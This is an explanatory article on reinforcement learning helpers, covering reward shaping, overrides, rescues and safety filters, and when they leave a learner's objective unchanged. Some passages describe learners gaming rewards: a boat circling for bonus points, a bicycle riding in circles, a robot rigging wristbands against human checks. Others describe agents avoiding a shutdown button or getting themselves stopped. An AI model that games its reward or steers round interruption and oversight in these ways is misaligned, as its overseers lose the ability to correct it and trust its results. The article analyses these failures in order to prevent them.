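# Designing external helpers in reinforcement learning that leave the learner's reward unchanged

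## Learners, rewards and the ways a helper can act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. Nobody tells it which action was right. This makes the method widely applicable, because a designer only needs to be able to score outcomes, but it also makes learning slow. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, went through 180 years' worth of play in each day of training (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*).

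Designers rarely let a learner train without help. They give bonus rewards for progress, suggest moves, block dangerous ones, or pick up a robot that has fallen over. A helper is any person, program or second agent that does something like this from outside the learner. Help usually speeds up learning or prevents damage. It can also change what the learner learns to do, sometimes even when the task's own reward is unchanged.

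### States, actions and returns

The usual model of the learner's situation is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), illustrates the model with an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The two states are battery high and battery low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, which receives a reward of −3 and starts again with a full battery.

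A policy is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step counts for about 0.39, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10. A learner gives more weight to later rewards when γ is closer to 1.

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. A learner that knew Q for the best possible policy would not need to plan, because it could take the action with the highest Q in each state.

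Some invented numbers for the robot illustrate Q. Suppose a search collects two cans on average, a wait collects half a can, γ is 0.9, and each search has a 50% chance of lowering the battery by one level. When the battery is low, Q is then about 12.4 for recharging and 11.3 for searching, so the best policy is to recharge. If a rescue carries no penalty, Q rises to 14.5 for searching but only to 13.95 for recharging, and the best policy is to keep searching until the battery runs out and someone rescues the robot. The robot therefore recharges itself only because rescues are penalized, and with these numbers any penalty above about 0.76 is enough.

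### Two ways of learning action values

A learner does not normally know the transition probabilities, so it cannot calculate Q like this. It keeps an estimate for every state and action and corrects the estimate as it goes. Suppose it took action a in state s, received reward r, arrived in state s′ and there took action a′. Two classic algorithms make these corrections:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

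Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far one step of experience moves the estimate. The two lines differ only in the term that follows γ. Q-learning puts in the value of the best action b available in s′, whatever the learner goes on to do there. Sarsa puts in the value of the action the learner actually takes next. (The name spells out s, a, r, s′, a′.)

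Suppose the current estimate is 5, r is −1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The best action in s′ has an estimate of 10, but the learner takes one with an estimate of 2. Q-learning's target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which raises the current estimate to 5.3. Sarsa's target is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, which lowers it to 4.58.

The learner might take the worse action because it is exploring, which every learner has to do some of the time. Sarsa is on-policy because it learns the value of the behaviour it follows, including exploratory actions. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of the best policy while following another. In an ordinary Markov decision process, both can learn the best policy, but Sarsa does so only if its random exploration dies away. Sutton and Barto credit Watkins and Dayan with the rigorous proof in 1992 that Q-learning converges, and Singh and colleagues with the proof for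 Sarsa in 2000.

A helper can make Sarsa and Q-learning differ again. If the helper replaces the learner's action in s′, standard Sarsa uses the replacement as the next action in its update, while Q-learning still uses the action with the highest estimated value.

### Six channels

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, reviewed techniques for helping a learner and sorted them partly by where the outside information enters: the reward, the state, the choice of action, the learner's internal workings, or the environment. A slightly different grouping, by what the helper does to the decision process, is more useful for judging whether the learner's objective stays the same, and it gives six channels.

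The most direct way for a helper to act is to add reward. DeepMind (2020) describes a learner steering a boat in the video game Coast Runners. The goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but the learner also got a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The policy that earned the most reward was to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

A helper can instead suggest an action. Bignold and colleagues consider a trainer who calls out "left" or "right" to a learner that already knows how to use these words and may or may not follow the advice. A suggestion leaves the states, transitions and rewards unchanged and affects only which experiences the learner collects. In theory, this makes it the mildest way for a helper to act, as long as the policy does not start taking the suggestion as an input.

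An override replaces the action the learner chose. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, mention a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car from driving off the road. The override leaves the reward function unchanged but changes what happens after the learner chooses an action, so the car can turn when the learner chose to go straight.

A helper can change what happens next through rescues, resets and shortcuts. The soda-can robot's rescue is one example. In the textbook exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a reset returns the pole to vertical after every failure. A person might provide a shortcut by carrying a robot past the hardest corner of a maze. Randløv (2000) went further in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* and altered the physics of the task itself.

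Hints change what the learner observes. For example, a learner in a maze might receive an arrow pointing to the exit along with its own coordinates. It will probably get out sooner, but a policy that has relied only on the arrow has learned nothing about the walls, and its behavior is unpredictable when the arrow is missing.

Finally, a helper can stop the episode, which is a single run of the task from a starting state to an end. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a real car to follow a lane using images from one camera. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took control. A stop can lower or raise the learner's total reward, depending on the rewards it cuts off, because everything after the end of an episode counts as zero. It lowered the car's total, because every further metre would have added reward. In a maze that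 gives a reward of −1 per step, a stop raises the total. A learner that needs 30 steps to get out scores −30, while one that the helper stops after 10 steps scores −10, so a learner that can get itself stopped has a reason to do so.

Real helpers combine these channels. A safety driver overrides the steering and ends the attempt in one movement, and the soda-can robot's rescue both changes the state and adds a penalty.

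### Why designers want the objective to survive

Sutton and Barto hold that the reward should specify what the learner should achieve, not how to achieve it. In chess, for example, the learner should be rewarded only for winning. If it is also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. They prefer to put knowledge about how to play into the learner's initial policy or value estimates.

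This advice is sound but hard to follow. A beginner that never wins a game learns nothing from a reward for winning, so designers tend to add bonuses and rescues. They want scaffolding, meaning help that changes how soon the learner finds the best policy without changing which policy is best.

Helpers also tend to be absent after training. Langlois and Everitt point out that if a supervisor overrides a car's steering during training but will not be there after deployment, the policy should not learn to rely on the supervisor. A high training score is then weak evidence of how well the learner will perform alone, because the learner and the helper produced it together.

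### The bicycle that rode in circles

The standard warning in this field, which *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) still cites, comes from work with a simulated bicycle at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the first stage, in which the learner had only to stay upright. At each step it received the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the bicycle's lean, and the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to the side. The only feedback was a punishment for falling over, after which the bicycle started again from the same spot. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average, the learner fell about 500 times before it learned to balance.

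In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used a variant of Sarsa that spreads each correction back over the preceding steps to train a learner to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. A learner that can barely balance will almost never reach a distant goal by accident, so in their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away.

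The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected the bonus on the half of each circle where it was heading towards the goal, and received no penalty on the half where it was heading away. The two researchers noted that circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle, which probably made the problem worse.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture that quotes the original passage, reduces the problem to four positions in a row and a goal with a reward of 100. Each step between positions has a reward of −1. Adding a bonus of 3 for every step forward raises the reward for that step to 2, while a step back still gives −1, so the learner gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Because the example has no discounting, repeating this forever earns more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

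With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the learner in this example would still ride to the goal. Going back and forth earns a higher return only when γ is above about 0.995. A faulty bonus may therefore be harmless until someone raises γ slightly.

Bignold and colleagues cite the same bicycle as a success because the extra reward made the learner faster. The two accounts are compatible, since rewarding progress was reasonable but the learner should not have been able to earn the reward twice for the same progress. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that are not differences in a potential, which is a number attached to each state. When a bonus is such a difference, a learner that moves away loses the reward it earned by moving closer. Their remedy preserves the set of best policies, which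 is one of four things that "leaving the reward unchanged" can mean. It can also mean that nobody has altered the reward signal, that the learner gains nothing by making help more or less likely, or that the policy is still the best one after the helper has gone.

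## Four meanings of leaving the reward unchanged

The four meanings are easy to confuse because they all hold at once in many simple tasks, but a task with a single choice is enough to separate them.

### The robot on the ledge

A robot has to reach a goal worth 10. It can take a safe road, which costs 4 in effort and so nets 6. Or it can take a ledge, where it slips with probability 0.3 and a fall is worth −20. There is no discounting. On its own, the robot can expect this much from the ledge:

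0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

The road is clearly better. Now suppose a helper stands under the ledge, catches the robot every time it slips and carries it to the goal. Every trip along the ledge ends at the goal, so the ledge is worth 10 and the robot should take it. The rewards are unchanged, because reaching the goal still gives 10 and a fall would still subtract 20 if one happened.

| Policy | Unassisted return | Assisted return |
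|---|---|---|
| Take the road | 6 | 6 |
| Take the ledge | 1 | 10 |

A policy's unassisted return is what it earns on average with the helper absent, and its assisted return is what it earns on average with the helper present. A learner that trains with the helper experiences only the assisted returns, shown in the right-hand column. If the helper then leaves, the robot keeps taking the ledge and earns 1 per trip, 5 less than it would earn on the road.

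The robot's average return falls by 9 when the helper leaves. Of that loss, 4 is unavoidable, because no policy earns more than 6 without the helper. The other 5 is due to the robot's mistake of relying on the helper. A fall in return therefore doesn't prove reliance. If the helper had instead cleared the road, so that taking the road netted 8, the return would fall by 2 when the helper left, and the road would still be the right choice.

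The helper does not have to be perfect to change the best policy. If it catches a fraction c of the slips, the ledge is worth

7 + 0.3 × [10c − 20(1 − c)] = 1 + 9c

which is more than 6 once c is above 5/9. A helper who catches six slips in ten is good enough to lure the robot off the road.

### What each meaning requires

Let R be the reward function and P the transition probabilities when the learner is alone, and let R′ and P′ be their counterparts with the helper present.

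The helper keeps the reward signal the same if R′ = R. This is the easiest condition to check, because a designer only has to compare the code that computes the reward. It does not restrict P′. The catcher under the ledge satisfies it, as does any helper who only rescues, overrides or gives hints.

Policy invariance compares R′ with R in the same dynamics, and it holds if both have the same set of optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function meet this condition. There has to be a number Ψ(s) for each state such that, for every state s and action a,

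E[ R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal under R and for no others. Ψ is the new value function, meaning what the best policy earns from each state under R′. The expectation is over the next state s′, so it depends on P, and a bonus that passes this test with one P can fail it with another. Bonuses based on a potential are an exception, because they preserve the optimal policies whatever P is.

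A learner is indifferent to help if its expected return stays the same when the helper becomes more or less likely to intervene. More generally, a designer may want rewards to depend on an event without giving the learner a motive to manipulate that event. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate this motive with a robot that works at a concert. At the door, it gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink. Later it serves at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it gives to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it gives to someone without. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot can guess a visitor's age correctly two times in three. Humans check 1% of visitors at random, correct any mistake and deduct 1 from the robot's reward for it. The robot gives everyone a wristband because this earns it 0.99 per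 visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if no policy can change its probability. The random choice of whom to check is unriggable, while the wristband is not. A learner has no reason to try to manipulate an unriggable event, but this is weaker than indifference, because the learner may still have a lot to gain from the event even though it can't make the event more likely.

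The point at which the comparison is made also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a robot that receives a reward for shutting down, equal to what it would expect to get by continuing from the shutdown button. The robot loses nothing by shutting down at the button, but it can still have a reason to avoid the button. Suppose a robot at the button can expect a reward of 4 if it continues, while a route without a button is worth 6. A reward of 4 for shutting down makes the robot indifferent at the button, but it will take the other route. The learner therefore has to be indifferent from the earliest point at which it can affect the chance of an intervention.

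Independence from help holds if the policy the learner acquired under R′ and P′ is still optimal under R and P. Only this definition of the four concerns what happens after the helper is gone. Whether it holds can depend on the learning algorithm, since not every algorithm finds the policy with the highest assisted return. If the learner does maximise assisted return, independence is certain only if every policy that is optimal with the helper is also optimal without it.

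### Which meanings imply which

Keeping the same reward signal trivially implies policy invariance, because the reward function has not changed. It does not imply indifference or independence. The robot on the ledge is not indifferent to the helper's intervention, because if it slips, a catch raises its result from −20 to 10, a gain of 30. It also lacks independence, because it is on the wrong path once the helper leaves.

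Policy invariance can hold even when the reward signal changes. For example, doubling every reward makes the road worth 12 and the ledge worth 2, but the robot still takes the road. Policy invariance implies independence if the helper only adds rewards. P′ is then the same as P, so the policies that are best with the bonuses are also best without them. The implication fails if the helper also catches the robot.

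Indifference does not imply independence. Suppose the helper misses some of the slips and pays the robot 30 for each one it misses. A missed slip is now worth −20 + 30 = 10, the same as a catch, so the robot gains nothing by making a catch more likely. It still takes the ledge, because every trip is worth 10, and it still earns only 1 per trip when the helper and the payments are gone. (A charge for each catch can make the two outcomes equal at the lower value instead, which does repair the example.)

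Independence does not imply indifference either. Suppose nobody guards the ledge, but on half of all trips a driver gives the robot a lift along the road, which raises the road's net reward from 6 to 8. The road then yields 7 on average with the driver around and 6 without, and is the best choice in both cases. The robot is therefore independent of the driver, but it is not indifferent to the lifts because each one adds 2 to its reward.

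Suppose the robot has a horn that always brings the driver but reduces the robot's reward by 0.5 each time it sounds. While the driver is around, a robot that sounds the horn earns 7.5, which is more than 7. After the driver has gone, a robot that still sounds the horn earns 5.5 and wastes 0.5 on every trip. So the robot without a horn was independent only because it had no way to act on its preference. A designer who relies on this must be sure that none of the learner's actions works like the horn, which is hard to check when there are thousands of actions.

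### An objective includes the dynamics

A reward function assigns a value to each possible event. Ranking policies also requires the transition probabilities, which help determine how likely each event is under each policy. A learner's objective therefore consists of both the reward function and the transition probabilities, and a helper can change the objective by changing either one.

Orseau and Armstrong identify the same problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Their example is a warehouse robot that has more incentive to stay indoors because people keep shutting it down outside, and they write that the human intervention "inherently modifies the task".

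Two changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. With nobody there to catch the robot, a bonus of 4 for taking the ledge raises the ledge's value from 1 to 5. This is still less than the road's 6, so the bonus satisfies policy invariance. Without the bonus, a helper who catches one slip in three raises the ledge's value to 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4, and the road is again best. With both the bonus and the helper, the ledge is worth 8, which is more than the road. Testing each change separately would not reveal this problem.

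Two reward functions can be equivalent in one setting and very different in another. For example, a new reward function could give −2 for reaching the goal by the ledge and 8 for falling off. Without a helper, the ledge is still worth 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 8 = 1, and the road is still best. With a helper that catches every slip, the ledge is worth 10 under the original rewards and −2 under the new ones.

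Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any two sets of dynamics, there is a reward function that gives the same expected rewards as the true one under the first set, but any chosen expected rewards under the second, wherever the two sets differ. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state, as they do here, so a designer can rule it out by making rewards depend only on the current state and action. That would not have kept the robot on the road, because the −20 could instead be attached to the state of lying at the bottom.

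### A helper who never leaves

One could object that relying on the helper is no more a fault than relying on a bridge, if the helper will always be under the ledge. P′ is then how the world works, and a robot that kept to the road would give up 4 per trip for no benefit.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a formal version of this idea. A safety filter is a program that checks every action the learner proposes and overrides the dangerous ones. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment, so a proposed action has the consequences and the reward of whatever action the filter lets through.

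The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. It also assumes that the filter's rule and the environment do not change over time, that training starts in safe states, and that rewards are bounded. Under these conditions, any policy that is optimal in the filtered environment earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails, as long as the same filter stays in place when the policy is run.

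Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks with a simulated car, training each method five times. With a filter that simulated each action's outcome in advance, the car committed no safety violations during training. Its final returns matched or exceeded those of two standard methods that trained without a filter. The filters only approximated a perfect one, so the approach seems to work somewhat beyond the theorem's exact conditions.

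But the theorem covers the policy and the filter together. Suppose the helper turns the robot back to the road whenever the robot chooses the ledge, instead of catching it. Both choices now earn 6, the most a robot can earn without risking a fall, so the theorem holds. "Choose the ledge" is now one of the optimal policies, but it earns 1 without the helper.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, use the term "action aliasing" for when the filter replaces many different unsafe actions with the same safe one, so the learner gets the same reward for all of them. They describe the result as "an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment". One can instead count the filter as part of the policy. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same either way. The choice can still affect the results of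 training, and it matters a great deal if somebody later removes the filter.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles, using soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, and a filter that corrected unsafe actions. When the robots ran without the filter, all of them reached their goals, but there was a collision in 98.3% of 300 test episodes. The robots had learned to reach their goals while the filter handled collision avoidance.

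So the objection holds only if the helper stays. A helper might also stay but get worse. By the formula above, the ledge remains the best choice as long as the helper catches more than five slips in nine. If a robot trained with a perfect helper and its helper now catches two slips in three, the robot is still right to take the ledge, although it earns 7 instead of 10. If the helper now catches only half, the ledge is worth 5.5 and the robot should have learned to take the road. The safest course is to keep the helper exactly as it was in training. For this reason, *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robot policies to avoid unnecessary overrides, treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment.

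Some helpers cannot count as part of the environment even if they are permanent. Langlois and Everitt point out that one can rewrite an override as part of the transition probabilities only if the override depends on nothing about the policy beyond what it does in the current state. If a supervisor inspects the whole policy and stops the robot on the road because of what it would do on the ledge, the road's transition probabilities cannot include that override.

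A designer may also want the learner to disregard a permanent helper. Orseau and Armstrong argue that human interruptions should count as external to the task, and that a learner should act as if it will never be interrupted again. Even when a helper is permanent, the designer must still choose whether to count it as part of the task.

The objection also assumes that the reward function includes everything that matters, but reward functions often leave out the burden on the helper. If each catch places a burden of k on the helper, in units of reward, then the ledge is worth 10 − 0.3k to the robot and the helper together, which beats the road only when k is below about 13.3. The robot's reward does not include k, so the robot will take the ledge even if every catch injures someone. Using a program as the helper reduces the burden, but the program still takes computing time. With 20 robots,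 the filter that Gadipudi and colleagues used took 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, while each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds. This was part of the reason they wanted robots that could do without the filter.

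## Extra rewards that cannot change the best policy

A bonus for approaching the goal needs a matching charge for moving away, or the learner may go round in circles like the bicycle. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out how large the charge has to be. The helper chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number. Each time the learner moves from a state s to a state s′, the helper adds a shaping reward of

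F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task's own reward. Their theorem is that the same policies are optimal with and without this addition. Φ can be any bounded function. A good choice reflects how promising each state is, but even a potential that points away from the goal leaves the best policy where it was.

### Why the additions cancel

Suppose the learner passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards it collects, discounted in the usual way, add up to

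[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The learner receives γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses γΦ(s₁) when it leaves. The same cancellation happens in every later state, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, because γ is less than 1 and Φ is bounded. The extra rewards therefore change the return of every path from s₀ by −Φ(s₀), which the learner's actions cannot affect because s₀ is already fixed.

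The action values change in the same way:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the actions keep their order. This holds for the action values of any policy, not only the best one. As Klassen points out, near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. For example, a policy whose return is 0.1 below the best without shaping is still 0.1 below the best with shaping.

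### A corridor with three positions

A corridor has two positions, s₀ and s₁, followed by a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From s₀ the learner can only step forward, and from s₁ it can step forward or back. Going straight from s₀ to the goal gives a return of 0.9. A helper assigns potentials of 0 to s₀, 5 to s₁ and 0 to the goal.

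| Step | Task reward | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| s₁ back to s₀ | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |
| s₁ to the goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |

A loop from s₀ to s₁ and back earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Finishing earns 4.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 5) = 0.9, the same as without shaping, because the potential of s₀ is 0. In s₁, shaping lowers the value of stepping forward from 1 to −4 and the value of stepping back from 0.81 to −4.19. Both drop by 5, so stepping forward is still better by 0.19.

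Suppose the helper adds a bonus of 4.5 for the step from s₀ to s₁ and subtracts nothing for the step back. A learner that finishes earns 4.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.4. A learner that loops forever earns 4.5 on every second step, which adds up to 4.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 23.7.

Even a small error in the extra reward can change the best policy. Suppose a designer leaves out γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which adds 5 for going forward and subtracts 5 for coming back. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 4.5, and each loop earns 0.5. Looping forever is then worth about 2.6, more than the 1.4 for finishing.

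### Other bonuses fail somewhere, not everywhere

The theorem also has a converse. If a shaping reward is not a discounted difference of potentials, then adding it makes a wrong policy optimal for some transition probabilities and task reward. Ng, Harada and Russell qualify this with "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that people sometimes overlook this condition and conclude that every useful bonus must have the potential form.

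In the corridor, a small change in the goal's reward can make a plain bonus unsafe. Suppose the step from s₀ to s₁ earns a bonus of 0.2. If the goal's reward is 1, finishing earns 1.1 and looping forever earns only about 1.05, so the best policy is still to finish. If the goal's reward is 0.9, finishing earns only 1.01, so the learner should loop.

A designer who knows the task can therefore use other bonuses. For example, *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) points out that in a task that never ends, a bonus does not change the best policy if its expected value is the same for every action in every state. The inequality of Skalse and colleagues in the previous section covers every other case, but checking it requires the transition probabilities. A designer who has those could often calculate the best policy directly, without a bonus.

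### Shaping as a head start

Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can only help by changing how the learner reaches that policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that use Q-learning. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its initial estimate for every action in a state s is higher by Φ(s). The paper shows that if both go through the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts at every update.

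In the corridor, the shaped learner starts with all estimates at 0. When it steps from s₀ to s₁, its error is 4.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 4.5. The other learner starts with estimates of 0 in s₀ and 5 in s₁, so its error for the same step is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. For the step to the goal, the shaped learner's error is 1 − 5 − 0 = −4 and the other learner's is 1 − 5 = −4. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most learners choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, so the two also behave identically. Wiewiora adds that the result extends to Sarsa.

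For a learner with a table of values, the helper could write Φ into the table before training and do nothing more. It helps only by providing a better first guess, which matters most at the beginning and less as the learner gains experience. A bad potential therefore does the same damage as bad starting values. In tasks where the learner has to find a goal, starting estimates that are too low can make the search time exponential in the number of states and actions.

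The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy. In the corridor, this gives potentials of 0.9, 1 and 0. The total reward is then 0 for both steps forward and −0.19 for the step back, so the learner can detect the mistake after one step.

Even this ideal potential can fail if the learner's initial estimates do not fit it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave it to a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid. The learner found the route quickly when its initial estimates were 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1. Starting at 1, it has to try every action, perhaps several times, before it can identify the best one. If it starts at −1, it can settle on the first mediocre action it tries.

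Müller and Kudenko also showed that adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can make a large difference, although in theory it should not matter. They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a valley, and the learner receives a reward of −1 per step. They used the car's speed as the potential and trained a deep Q-network, which estimates action values with a neural network. With γ = 0.99, lowering all the potentials by 100 adds 1 to the reward of every step except the last, which cancels the −1. Learners trained with this shift performed best of those tested, while most of the other shifts did not produce a policy that reliably solved the task.

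### The same optimum, very different training

The equivalence with initial values is exact only for tables and similar methods. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) studied deep learning in 160 training runs with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The learner had to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by a strip of lava with one gap, and could see only a 7-by-7 patch around itself. One potential measured the straight-line distance to the goal, and another measured the length of the shortest path around obstacles.

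The success rate, averaged over training, was 0.56 without shaping, 0.84 with the shortest-path potential and 0.45 with the straight-line potential. The difference between the straight-line potential and no shaping was not reliable. Without shaping, the learner mainly struggled to find the gap. The shortest path leads through the gap, while a straight line may lead into the lava.

The experiment also included a plain bonus, which rewarded the learner for getting closer in straight-line distance but did not penalize it for moving away. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task, and the final policies looped in almost every episode. The bonus used the same distance information as the straight-line potential, so the missing penalty alone accounts for the difference.

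But the right formula did not guarantee success either. In an easier version with a wall instead of lava and a 5-by-5 view, all ten unshaped runs learned the task, while three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a small side effect of discounting, which gives the learner a small reward for every step it spends far from the goal. They shifted the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause is unknown.

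### When an episode ends

The proof relies on the term γᵀΦ(s_T) going to zero. If an episode stops after T steps, the term remains unless the potential of the last state is zero. In an example from Grześ, a learner can choose between two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1000. Arriving in the first earns 100 + 10γ and arriving in the second earns 1000γ, so the learner prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero in any state where an episode ends fixes this. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

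It is easy to forget to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, because the natural potential is highest at the goal. Training runs also often cut episodes off at a time limit, before the learner reaches an end state. Grześ sets the potential to zero there too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left it unchanged, because after 324 steps with γ = 0.99 the remaining term is at most 4% of the largest potential. If the time limit is only a convenience of training, a third option is to have the learner estimate what would have followed, so that the potentials continue to cancel.

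When the final potential is set to zero and the other potentials are negative, such as minus the distance to the goal, the last step gives a positive shaping reward of −Φ(s) no matter how the episode ends. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives the example of a learner that should fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. Breaking one ends the episode and gives the learner a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0.

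The learner gains nothing from this over a whole episode, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total if it succeeds, but it has not learned that early in training. In the lava task with the straight-line potential, stepping into the lava halfway along the route gave a reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. During the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. The optimal policy avoids the lava in both cases, but falls during training also matter when the learner is a real robot.

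Some designers choose not to set the potential of final states to zero. If only the goal gives a reward, a final potential of zero gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, however close it came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps the potentials of final states to speed up learning, even though this may change the best policy.

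### Potentials that change during training

A helper may want to revise its potentials as it learns more about the task, or learn them from scratch, for instance from a trainer's advice. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to this case. If Φₜ is the potential at step t, the shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

When the learner leaves a state, the helper must subtract the potential that state had when the learner arrived. Suppose the learner in the corridor reaches s₁ when the potential of s₁ is 5, and the helper lowers that potential to 2 before the learner leaves. The helper must still subtract 5. If it subtracted only 2, the learner would gain 4.5 − 0.9 × 2 = 2.7 from the loop, and a helper that kept raising and lowering the potential in this way would make looping better than finishing.

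Deep learners often break this rule by accident because they store past transitions and learn from them again. If the program recalculates the potential of the arrival state but keeps the old potential for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma explains that recalculating both with the current potential restores the standard form, but the learner then has a new set of values to learn each time the potential changes.

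Researchers disagree about when the extended theorem applies. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on it to keep improving the potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma argues that invariance in the original task does not follow when the potential depends on the learner's own changing estimates. The first view seems right about the total return, since the terms cancel along every path regardless of why the potential changes. But the reward for a given move depends on when the learner makes it, and a learner that keeps one value per state cannot represent that. The theorem does not guarantee that such a learner converges. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* uses the learner's own value estimates as the potential, which helped in some environments and made learning worse in others.

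### Several learners at once

When several learners share an environment, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The usual substitute for an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no learner can do better by changing only its own. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves that shaping also preserves them when each player has its own potential function, and that any other shaping reward fails to preserve them in some game.

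The condition on final states matters here as well. Grześ uses a game in which two players move twice and each end up with 10, 9 or −10. Ending with −10 is not an equilibrium, because the first player could have secured 9 by moving differently. If that final state has a large potential, it becomes an equilibrium. Without discounting, a potential above 20 makes it the most attractive result in the game.

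Preserving the equilibria is also a weaker guarantee than preserving the optimal policies. A single learner's optimal policies all earn the same return, so it doesn't matter which one it finds. But equilibria can differ in value. In this game, the results of 10 and 9 are both equilibria, and a shaping reward can move the players from the first to the second without violating the theorem.

### Which uses of a reward notice the change

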